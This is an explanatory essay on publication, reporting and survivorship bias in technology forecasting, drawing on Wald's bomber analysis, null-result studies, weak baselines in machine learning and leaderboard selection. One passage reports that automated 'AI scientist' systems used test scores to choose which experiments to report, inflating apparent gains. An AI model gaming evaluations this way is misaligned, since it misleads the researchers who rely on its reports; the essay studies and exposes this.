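# Publication bias and survivorship bias in technology forecasting

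## How unseen failures distort an estimate

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine or technique will appear, how well it will perform and how quickly people will adopt it. Forecasters rely on records of the past, such as published experiments, company announcements, product launches and histories of earlier inventions. These records include a larger share of the successes than of the failures, because people have more reason to write about attempts that worked and failed companies often leave no written record. A forecaster who treats the records as a fair sample will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of success. Psychologists, statisticians and medical researchers worked out most of what is known about this error, and their calculations apply to technology with little change. This includes artificial intelligence (AI), where much of the evidence consists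 of scores and demonstrations that developers chose to release.

### Three names for missing failures

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's result to affect whether it is published. In 1959 Theodore Sterling examined the papers in four leading psychology journals from 1955 that used a significance test, a check on how easily chance alone could have produced the data. Only 2.7% of them failed to find a significant effect. Either psychologists in 1955 almost never tested a wrong idea, or many of their failed tests were never published.

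Rosenthal (1979) gave the problem of unpublished studies its common name in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. He described an extreme case in which none of the effects studied in a field exist. Under the usual 5% threshold, chance would still produce a significant result in one study out of twenty. If journals accepted only significant results, they would publish that 5%, while the other 95% stayed in file drawers. Every published finding would then be false, even though nobody had lied. Rosenthal did not think real fields were this bad. He wanted to know how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a given conclusion.

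Reporting bias is the tendency, inside and outside journals, to disclose favourable results and leave out the rest. Catalog of Bias' *Reporting biases* treats it as an umbrella term for seven kinds of bias, including publication bias, delay in publishing unwelcome results, failure to cite them, and the quiet replacement of the outcome a study set out to measure with one that looked better. Dickersin and Chalmers (2010), in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, trace concern about such bias to Francis Bacon, who wrote in the seventeenth century that the human intellect is "more moved by affirmatives than by negatives". For technology, this broader concept is more useful than publication bias alone, since press releases and stage demonstrations never pass through a journal.

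Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be observed. It can occur even when nobody withholds information. For example, a bankrupt firm may leave no archive and an aircraft lost at sea cannot be inspected, so the observer sees a sample with too few failures.

### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, but the popular version claims much more than the documents support. In that version, American commanders saw that returning bombers had most of their holes in the fuselage and planned to add armour there. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines instead, because bombers hit in the engines had not returned.

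In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman checked the sources and found very little evidence for the best parts of the story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour. As Casselman understands it, the general policy of Wald's group was to answer the question it was given and leave military decisions to the military. The evidence for the commanders' mistake is somewhat better. W. Allen Wallis, who wrote the group's history, recalled long afterwards that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had devised methods for estimating how vulnerable those parts really were.

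*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) reprints the wartime memoranda that describe the methods. According to the publisher's note, analysts had applied the methods to data from Korea and Vietnam before the reprint appeared. One memorandum contains an invented example in which 400 planes set out on a mission and 359 return. Of the planes that return, 240 have no damage and the other 119 have 202 hits between them.

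Wald estimates q, the chance that a plane survives any single hit. He assumes that enemy fire accounts for every loss and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane. If 10 planes return with four hits each, then about 10/q⁴ planes must have taken four hits, since only a fraction q⁴ of such planes get home. He does the same calculation for one, two and three hits. The four results must add up to 160, the number of planes that did not come back untouched, which makes q about 0.85.

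Wald then compares each part's share of the holes with its share of the target area. The engines make up 35 of the plane's 130 square feet, or 27% of the target, but have only 39 of the 202 holes, or 19%. The fuselage makes up 35% of the target and has 39% of the holes. Some engine hits are missing from the sample because the planes that took them did not return. He calculates that a single hit has a 39% chance of bringing the plane down if it strikes the engines and a 5% chance if it strikes the fuselage.

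Besides the damage on returning planes, this calculation used the count of planes that set out and the spread of shots across a plane. Wald estimated the spread from surface area and noted that one could also find it by firing dummy bullets. He showed that the problem has no solution without the spread. If every hole on the returning planes is in one area, for example, the enemy may never have hit the other area, or every hit there may have been fatal, and the holes fit both explanations equally well. A technology forecaster is usually worse off than Wald, with no count of the projects that were started and no test that shows how often each kind of setback hits them.

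### What forecasters take in

How much unseen failures distort an estimate depends on the forecasting method, because different methods use different evidence. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a survey by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describes several of the main methods.

Trend extrapolation extends a series of past measurements. Moore's law, a familiar example, projects the improvement of computer processors from their past rate of improvement. A related technique fits an S-shaped curve to the spread of a new product to predict when it will saturate its market. The data come from systems that somebody built and measured, and from sales of products that people bought. A technology that stalled in the laboratory rarely leaves enough data to fit a curve.

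Expert judgement depends on what the experts have read, seen or heard. The best-known refinement is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for military forecasting after the Second World War. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, the organisers circulate a summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. This deals with dominant personalities and the pressure to agree, but it doesn't correct for a gap in what the whole panel has seen. If all the experts read the same journals and watched the same demonstrations, the median answer will be off in the same direction as the individual answers.

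Forecasters who use historical analogy predict what will happen to a technology from what happened to similar ones. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong proposed a procedure in which experts list as many comparable cases as they can think of and rate how similar each one is. The organiser then applies a fixed rule, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. The forecast therefore depends on which cases the experts remember, and people remember the telephone more readily than failed technologies from the same period.

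A reference class is the set of comparable past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. If 6 of 40 comparable devices reached the market within ten years, the forecaster starts from 15% and adjusts. Of these methods, this one is the most exposed to missing failures, because it divides the number of successes by the number of attempts, and that denominator should include the failures.

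The National Academies list completeness and potential bias among the things to check in statistical data, and warn forecasters to expect bias from sources with an interest in how people read the numbers. This is good advice but hard to follow, because judging by the data alone, a dataset that omits failures looks the same as one from a field that had few.

### From attempt to forecast

An attempt goes through several steps before a forecaster can count it. It works or fails, the people who made it write it up or drop it, they publish or announce it or leave it on a disk, and other people notice it or don't. The forecaster wants to know whether the attempt worked, but every step after that outcome filters which attempts get counted.

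Cochrane's *Bias due to missing results in a synthesis* (2021), a training presentation for people who review medical evidence, ranks results by how visible they are. The least visible are unpublished, followed by those that are available but hard to find, in a thesis or an obscure journal, then those in the main databases, and finally those that news outlets and drug companies actively spread. Dickersin and Chalmers report that in medical research, favourable results are more likely to be published, are published sooner, tend to appear in more prominent journals and are cited more often.

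They also report that journals reject only a small share of the studies that stay unpublished. Most of the rest were never submitted, and researchers usually explain that they were "not interested" in the results. Researchers have a professional duty to publish, so a start-up with a failed prototype is probably even less likely to report its results.

Forecasters apply the last filter themselves when they list past projects. Projects that ran out of money halfway, or that their owners merged into other projects, have no clear outcome and are easy to leave out, and few of them succeeded.

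### The reporting ratio

The combined effect of the filters comes down to one multiplication. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, s the chance that a success gets through to the forecaster, and f the chance that a failure does. Out of N attempts, the forecaster sees N × p × s successes and N × (1 − p) × f failures. Dividing the successes by the failures removes N and leaves

observed odds = p/(1 − p) × s/f

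or, in words, **observed odds of success = true odds × reporting ratio**. Odds are successes per failure, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The reporting ratio, s/f, is how many times likelier a success is to be reported than a failure.

If 5% of 2,000 attempts succeed, there are 100 successes and 1,900 failures. If 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures come to light, the forecaster sees 90 successes and 95 failures, and estimates a success rate of about 49%. Successes are 18 times as likely as failures to come to light (a reporting ratio of 90/5), so the odds of success appear to be 18 to 19 instead of 1 to 19.

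The distortion is not the same size everywhere:

| True success rate | Seen with a reporting ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 49% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

When success is rare, the apparent success rate is roughly the true rate times the ratio, so a forecaster can overestimate it by a factor of ten or more. When success is common, the success rate can't be overestimated by as much, but the failure rate can be greatly underestimated. In the bottom right-hand cell, a technology that fails half the time appears to fail one time in twenty, which is a serious error for anything that has to be reliable.

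A low reporting rate alone does not distort the estimate. If a field reports one attempt in a hundred regardless of outcome, s equals f, the ratio is 1 and the small sample is unbiased. The estimate can still be misleading when a field reports nearly every attempt, if the few it omits are all failures and failures were rare to begin with.

When results pass through several filters, the biases multiply. Suppose researchers are twice as likely to write up a success as a failure, a written-up success is three times as likely to be published as a written-up failure, and a published success is three times as likely to reach a forecaster as a published failure. None of these preferences is extreme, but together they make a success 18 times as likely as a failure to reach the forecaster.

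Published figures for the bias can't always go straight into the formula. Dickersin and Chalmers put the odds of publication for positive clinical findings at about two and a half times those for negative or null ones, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If half of the negative studies are published, their odds of publication are 1 to 1. The positive studies then have odds of 2.5 to 1, so 71% of them are published, and the reporting ratio is only about 1.4. The two ratios are close only when publication is rare for both groups.

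The formula also assumes that attempts are accurately reported as successes or failures, but some failures are published as successes. If that happened to just 1% of the failures in the example, the forecaster would see 109 apparent successes and 95 failures, and the apparent success rate would rise from 49% to 53%.

The same rule applies to Wald's bombers. Shots hit the engines and the fuselage in the ratio 35 to 45, the ratio of their areas. A plane survives an engine hit 61% of the time and a fuselage hit 95% of the time, so an engine hit is about 0.64 times as likely as a fuselage hit to be counted. Multiplying 35/45 by 0.64 gives about one half, which matches the 39 engine holes and 78 fuselage holes in his example. His warning also applies to forecasting. A forecaster needs another source for the reporting ratio to work back from the apparent success rate to the true one, because an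 apparent rate of 49% fits both a true rate of 5% with a reporting ratio of 18 and a true rate of 49% with no bias. In Rosenthal's extreme case, even knowing the ratio would not help, because f is zero and the published record contains only successes whatever the true rate is.

### What one success can settle

One sound success is enough to prove an existence claim, which is a claim that something can be done at all. If a machine has flown, powered flight is possible, no matter how many unreported attempts crashed. A rate claim, which is a claim about how often something succeeds, also requires a count of attempts. Without that count, a success shows only that the rate is above zero.

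Missing failures can undermine a claim that something exists when luck could have produced the apparent success. A sound mathematical proof stays sound no matter how many failed proofs came before it. A statistically significant result counts as evidence because chance would rarely produce it, but the more experiments people run, the more likely it is that at least one will reach significance by chance. In Rosenthal's extreme case, each published paper appears to demonstrate an effect but doesn't. Repeating the experiment, or checking the result by a method that doesn't depend on luck, solves this problem.

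Forecasts also divide into existence questions and rate questions, though people often word them in a way that hides the difference. Existence questions include whether any AI system will prove a certain theorem by 2030 and whether a battery of a given energy density can be built. Rate questions include whether a hospital can rely on a diagnostic system, what share of a field's open problems will be solved next year, whether a particular start-up will deliver what it promises, and how much money a firm will save by automating a task. The common mistake is to answer a rate question with evidence about existence, inferring "it can be done on demand" from "it has been done".

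Forecasts of dates fall between the two. Each point on a chart of records, which shows the best performance achieved by each year, is an existence claim, so missing failures do not make it false. Extending the line gives a reasonable forecast of the next record if the number of attempts keeps growing as it did before. A method that works 5% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in about 14 independent tries and a 95% chance in about 60. A field that goes from 14 tries a year to 60 will therefore look from its records as though its methods had improved, even though each try is as likely to fail as before.

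## What journals and conferences leave out

Dickersin and Chalmers found that most unpublished studies in medicine are never submitted to a journal. Measuring how many studies go missing, and at which step, requires a complete list of the studies carried out, which few fields keep. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that pays for survey experiments.

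### Where null results disappear

Researchers apply to TESS with a proposal, reviewers accept fewer than a quarter of them, and a survey firm runs the chosen experiments on representative samples of American adults. Every study in the archive had therefore passed a quality check and had a large enough sample before anyone knew its result. Franco and colleagues found out what happened to 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and writing to the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found none. They called a result strong if the researchers reported support for most of their hypotheses, null if they reported support for few or none, and mixed otherwise.

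| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |

Strong results were about three times as likely as null results to be published, mostly because researchers were more likely to write them up. They wrote up 96% of their strong results and 35% of their null results, a ratio of 2.7. Journals published 64% of the papers with strong results and 59% of those with null results, a ratio of 1.1. The second ratio is based on only 17 null papers, so the comparison could have missed a moderate preference among journals for strong results.

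Journals may still influence what researchers write. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed explanations from people who had dropped a null result. Fifteen thought no journal would publish it, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

Published papers also omit results. Franco and colleagues compared political science questionnaires with the resulting articles and found that studies measured 8.7 outcomes on average but reported 5.5. These omissions matter because each extra outcome measured is another chance of a false positive. With nine independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 37%.

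These were all survey experiments, but there is little reason to think other fields do better, since researchers who have won a competitive grant have more reason than most to publish whatever they find. Counts of published papers are at least consistent with a publication filter of this size. Daniele Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, across many disciplines. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that the share with positive results exceeded 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

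Nearly nine in ten of the 2005 papers in Fanelli's sample supported their hypotheses. Like Sterling's figure for 1955, this could mean that researchers rarely test wrong ideas, but selective publication could also explain part of it. In the TESS archive, null results made up 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the published papers. If the same filtering had applied to Fanelli's 2005 papers, about a quarter of the underlying studies would have failed to support their hypotheses.

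### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

In machine learning, where programs learn from examples, success usually means that a new method beats an older one. A failed method can therefore appear in print as a success if researchers compare it with a weak enough alternative. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured how often this happened in research on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as fluid pressure and velocity vary across space and time.

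Engineers solve these equations approximately, often by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that are set during training, can learn from solved examples and may then produce an approximate answer faster. Speed is its main attraction, so a fair test of speed is essential.

McGreivy and Hakim searched the publications of 258 researchers, along with papers that cited either of two key articles. They found 82 articles, published up to April 2023, that used machine learning on a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or use of computing resources with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning did better, four that it did worse, and two that the results were similar or varied.

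They judged the 76 claims by two rules. The first was to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Some authors had timed their network against the highly precise solver that generated its training data, although that solver could run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid. The second rule was to compare against an efficient standard method for the equation in question, because a good method can be hundreds of times faster than a poor one.

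Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 made a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller speedups, which makes the largest reported speedups the least reliable.

They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat machine learning in seven. The most cited article had reported a network about 1,000 times faster than its rival, but against the stronger baseline it was only 7 times faster. In another article, a method that had seemed 1,000 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. The two researchers concentrated on highly cited work and simple equations, so "seven in ten" is not an estimate for the whole field, but the results do show that some of its best-known papers contained these errors.

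Weak baselines pose a different problem for forecasters than missing papers do, because they make failures appear as published successes. A reporting ratio cannot correct for this, and even a complete archive of unpublished work would have left those papers counted as successes.

### Comparisons that authors leave out

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for what was missing from articles on machine learning for such equations. In a random sample, they found 232 articles whose abstracts mentioned a positive or negative experimental result. Of these abstracts, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. When they read the 82 articles closely, they found that some authors gave running times for some equations but not others, and some used a stronger baseline in the main text than in the abstract.

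Another test looked at physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which are trained to satisfy the equation itself. Specialists know that they are far slower than standard solvers on ordinary simulation problems. Of 60 randomly chosen PINN papers, five (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract and seven mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 61 (80%) put it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim attribute the difference to outcome reporting bias.

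The comparison is uneven because the review included the 76 papers only if they compared speed or cost somewhere, while the PINN papers did not have to meet that condition. Of the seven PINN papers that did compare speed, five did so in the abstract, which is about the same proportion as among the 76. It is more telling that the other 53 of the 60 PINN papers did not report how slow the method was.

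The evidence for publication bias is less direct than the evidence for selective reporting within papers. Only four of the 82 articles reported that their method did worse than the one it was compared with, and some methods that had worked on one equation did worse when other researchers tried them on different ones. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence rather than proof because they had no list of abandoned projects.

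In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy (2025) describes one such project of his own. In 2019, as a doctoral student at Princeton, he replaced an equation from the original PINN paper with another simple one from plasma physics. The network's output looked nothing like the exact solution until he had tuned it extensively. On a slightly harder equation, no amount of tuning worked. A friend at another university reported failing too.

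The inventors of PINNs had noticed that settings that worked for one equation could fail for another, but they showed no examples of failure. McGreivy presented his own failures only on a poster at an obscure conference. Four years passed before anyone published a paper on how PINNs fail. That paper now has almost a thousand citations, which suggests that many others had run into the same trouble.

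Some specialists accepted the criticism, while others thought it too broad. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google Research had independently reached similar conclusions, said the review summed up why he had moved on to weather and climate modelling. Johannes Brandstetter, co-founder of a company that sells AI-driven simulations, argued that AI might do better on complex industrial problems. The replications mostly covered simple equations in simple shapes, so they can't show whether he is right.

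### Wider and newer counts

Fluid simulation may also be an unusually bad case. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between computing methods from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025 in 27 disciplines. In 1,122 of the comparisons, a neural network replaced another kind of method. In 19% of those replacements, the network needed more computing resources to run and performed no better.

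Unfavourable comparisons are therefore published, at least as single rows in a table. The average paper supplied about nine comparisons, and the same table may show one network losing and another winning. Manso and colleagues also accepted the rival methods used in each paper, so their figures do not correct for weak baselines.

They checked for one form of selective reporting. Only 45% of all comparisons included numerical computing costs, and authors might report them mainly when they make AI look good. Among the 1,122 replacements, however, numerical costs were about as common when AI performed better as when it didn't. A difference at least as large as theirs would arise by chance about 81% of the time.

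This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test sorted the comparisons by performance, while the worry was that authors hide how much computation their networks need. The published figures allow a rough check on that. Networks that replaced conventional scientific computing, such as a physical simulation, usually needed less computation, and 46% of those comparisons gave numerical figures for it. Networks that replaced traditional statistics usually needed more, and 36% of those comparisons gave figures. Authors may be leaving out figures that look bad, or people who replace a slow simulation may care more about running time.

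*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2,289 studies of AI systems that save computing by sending each input to only some of their parts. Some designs pick a few parts, while others blend the output of many, which is less likely to save computing. The effect on computing was missing from 19% of the studies of designs that pick parts and 47% of the studies of designs that blend them. The two designs have different uses, which may explain some of the gap, but selective reporting would produce the same pattern.

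Mai and colleagues also compared papers in named journals and conferences with preprints, which authors post online themselves. Of the papers with a named venue, 78.8% reported better quality than the baseline, compared with 73.5% of the preprints. The odds ratio was 1.33 after they adjusted for system type and year. The reporting ratio was smaller, as a paper with a quality gain was only about 1.2 times as likely as one without to have a named venue. This agrees with the TESS figures, in which the journals' choice of papers made little difference. Neither comparison of written papers covers experiments that nobody wrote up.

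The 79% figure from fluid simulation may not apply to AI research in general. In their review, Mai and colleagues judged the baselines adequate in 72% of the papers with an experimental comparison, and nearly half of all the reports described at least one outcome that was worse or mixed. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the criteria were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the problem varies a lot between fields.

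### When software does the research

So far the selection has come from people who lose interest in a result or expect an editor to reject it. "AI scientist" systems now carry out whole research projects, using large language models (the kind of network behind chatbots) to propose hypotheses, write code, run experiments and draft the paper. They can try many more variants than a person could, so how they choose which one to report matters more.

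Suppose 20 variants of a method all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is scored on 1,000 test questions. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average, so a paper that reports only that variant will show a false gain of nearly three points. Researchers normally prevent this by choosing between variants on separate validation data and using the test data once, at the end.

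In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source systems kept to that practice. They took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, giving the best score to the experiment with the worst training and validation results, and had each system choose again.

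The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training results before the test scores were reversed, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were using test scores to decide what to report, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily.

This flaw is hard to notice from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model check research projects, half of them flawed, for four kinds of flaw, including this one. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The systems date from 2025, and a developer could remove this flaw by hiding the test scores until the end. An advantage of automated research over human research is that the software can log every attempt, so readers can count the attempts if somebody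 releases the logs.

Automated systems may also pick up bias from the papers they learn from and search. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) measures how one-sided a literature is as the share of its hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. When a project repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% of the results held up. If papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful, the gap is 56 percentage points.

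Chauhan expects AI scientist systems to worsen publication bias in three ways. A search for evidence on a hypothesis tends to retrieve papers that support it, a language model can turn mixed findings into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer may rate confident claims more highly. One example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control depletes a limited supply of it. A large multi-laboratory study found little support for it, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose it as a promising line of research.

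This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Chauhan multiplies assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 to conclude that the three stages together amplify the distortion 2.18 times. Other research suggested these factors, but none was measured in a working AI scientist. Lee proposes a more direct test, which would give language models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and have them estimate each one's chance of success. If the one-sided literature has biased the models, their estimates for the failed trials should be too high. Lee has no results yet.

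### Whether failed experiments are worth publishing

There is a reasonable case for not publishing failed machine-learning experiments. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong, but also because of a bug, a badly chosen setting, too little data or too short a training run. One failure is therefore weak evidence against an idea, while one sound success shows that it can work. Lee, who wants more failures published, concedes that a computational experiment that does not converge may reflect "an implementation choice rather than a scientific finding".

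Lee argues that failures have become worth publishing. Researchers used to ignore them because finding a relevant failure took longer than trying the idea again, but language models can now search huge numbers of records quickly. Failures could also serve as training data and help automated reviewers recognise weak work. The claim about reviewers is untested, but there is some evidence for the one about training. In 2025, Alessandra Toniato and colleagues found that adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions.

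Lee suggests dealing with uninformative failures by sorting them into flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which. Many failed machine-learning experiments would fall into the last group, so sorting doesn't solve this problem.

Failures become more informative when many are reported. Suppose that a sound method still fails in half of the laboratories that try it, because people make mistakes, while an unsound method always fails. One reported failure then doubles the odds that the method is unsound, and five independent failures multiply those odds by 32. Five failures from laboratories that all used the same faulty code would add much less. When McGreivy first failed with PINNs, he could not easily have known whether he or the method was at fault. A dozen similar reports would have helped him a good deal, but most people with such a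 result had no more reason than he did to publish it.

The objection is also weaker when the claim is about how often a method works rather than whether it can work. A failure caused by a bug is poor evidence that a method can't work, but it should be counted when estimating how often teams succeed with it, because later teams will have bugs too. McGreivy and Hakim similarly argue that scientists in other fields need negative results to judge whether machine-learning methods will help them, whatever those results are worth within machine-learning research.

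Even a one-line record that a team tried a method and gave up helps in estimating the method's success rate. Lee warns that large numbers of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. A count of attempts would need some minimum standard of effort, because half-hearted attempts would make a good method look unreliable.

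## How companies choose the demonstrations and scores they show

A company promoting a product can repeat a trial until one goes well, or build several versions of a system, and show the public the best. This is best-of-N selection, where N is the number of attempts or versions. Forecasters usually see nothing when a researcher drops a null result, but here they see a result, and it is often genuine. What they can conclude from it depends on N, which companies seldom publish.

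### One success out of many tries

If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A robot that folds a shirt correctly 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of doing it at least once in 100 tries. Reliability is much harder, because every try has to succeed. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right.

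| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one in 100 tries | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost never |
| 20% | 89% | almost always | almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost always | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost always | almost always | 35% |
| 99% | almost always | almost always | 90% |

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a company's robot works 90% of the time or 2% of the time. If the company announces a single try in advance, the good robot is 45 times as likely to succeed as the bad one. If the company films 100 tries and shows one success, the good robot is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the bad one has an 87% chance of doing so too. The clip therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the good robot by only 1.15.

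Real tries are rarely independent. A robot that can't grip a certain fabric will fail on it every time, so the chance of at least one success in 100 tries with the same shirt may be lower than 87%. The same dependence can make long runs of success more common than the table suggests.

### The best of several versions

Companies also choose between versions of a system, usually by testing each one and keeping the highest scorer. Luck inflates the best score, as with the 20 variants of a research method. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will on average be too high by about two standard errors (a standard error is the typical chance error in one score). This excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1.5 standard errors for ten to 2.5 for a hundred.

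Real differences between versions shrink the error, because the top score then belongs more often to a version that deserves it. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as

√(V × (1 − λ)) × m

where V is the variance of the error in a score (the standard error squared), λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, and m is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 2 when N is 27.

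If the standard error is 10 points and all 27 versions are equally good, λ is zero and the winner's score is 20 points too high. If the versions' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points, λ is one half and the overestimate falls to 14 points. The winner is also about 14 points better than the average version, so the company gains by choosing it. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the overestimate is 9 points and the winner is 36 points better than average.

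Retesting the chosen version on fresh data gives an unbiased score, provided that nobody uses the retest to choose again. Combining the fresh data with the old reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If a company chooses a version based on 2,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, the combined score is still inflated by half as much as the original.

The same inflation appears on public rankings even when every company enters just one model, because the model in first place is partly there by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *SOTA or Luck?* on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For one of these, SWE-bench Verified, they had the results of 173 models on 500 programming tasks. They drew 5,000 samples of about 270 tasks each, ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After rescaling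 this excess to 500 tasks, they estimated that the two models tied for first place, at 79.2%, had scores about 0.9 percentage points too high.

The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Their correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

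This inflation matters more for claims about who is ahead than for forecasts of progress. If every record is about 0.9 points too high, a line through the records is too high by the same amount, but its slope is right. Thirteen increases of about 0.8 points in a year come to roughly 0.9 points a month, so the inflation would make a forecast date about a month too early.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

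Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The organisers turn these votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points wins about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions privately on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they identified 10 private versions from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, all in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. Meta tested another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

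The size of the advantage is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulation in which testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. In another, they put the gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points. These figures are inconsistent, because testing fewer versions should give a smaller gain. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how widely the versions' scores varied, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

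Singh and colleagues also ran a live test on Arena, entering two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that enters several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can gain a higher rank from that noise.

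Luck alone probably added roughly 10 to 20 points, which is enough to pass several rivals where scores are close but far less than 100. The two copies had margins of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was between 10 and 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would make the best of 27 about 10 points too high.

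Larger gains require versions that really differ. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap probably reflected a real difference, at least as Arena's voters judged it.

Neither side was neutral. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product.

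Companies have a reasonable defence of private testing. A developer usually finishes with several candidates that are good at different things and has to release one. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the ranking's operators as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private tests, but object that companies can hide the scores they don't like and that some companies test far more versions than others.

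The defence assumes that the company releases the version it tested, which Meta didn't do with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators described the ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. Even if every score in such a set were accurate, a buyer could not get a single model that achieved all of them.

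The ranking's rules have since changed. Under an older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the operators gave a provider its unreleased model's score privately and then removed the model. After the dispute, LMArena began marking a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the provider had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Whether 2,000 votes are enough depends on whether the operators combine them with votes from before the release. Arena's rules, last updated in April 2026, also require a provider to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

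This addresses providers substituting one model for another, but readers still can't learn how many versions a provider tested. Arena says it publishes results only for publicly available models, so the rejected versions' scores remain unpublished. Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions each provider can test at once, for example to three.

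### Two edited videos

A company has more control over what it shows in a promotional video than in a benchmark, which has fixed tasks and a scoring rule. For a video, the company chooses the task, the camera angle and the take.

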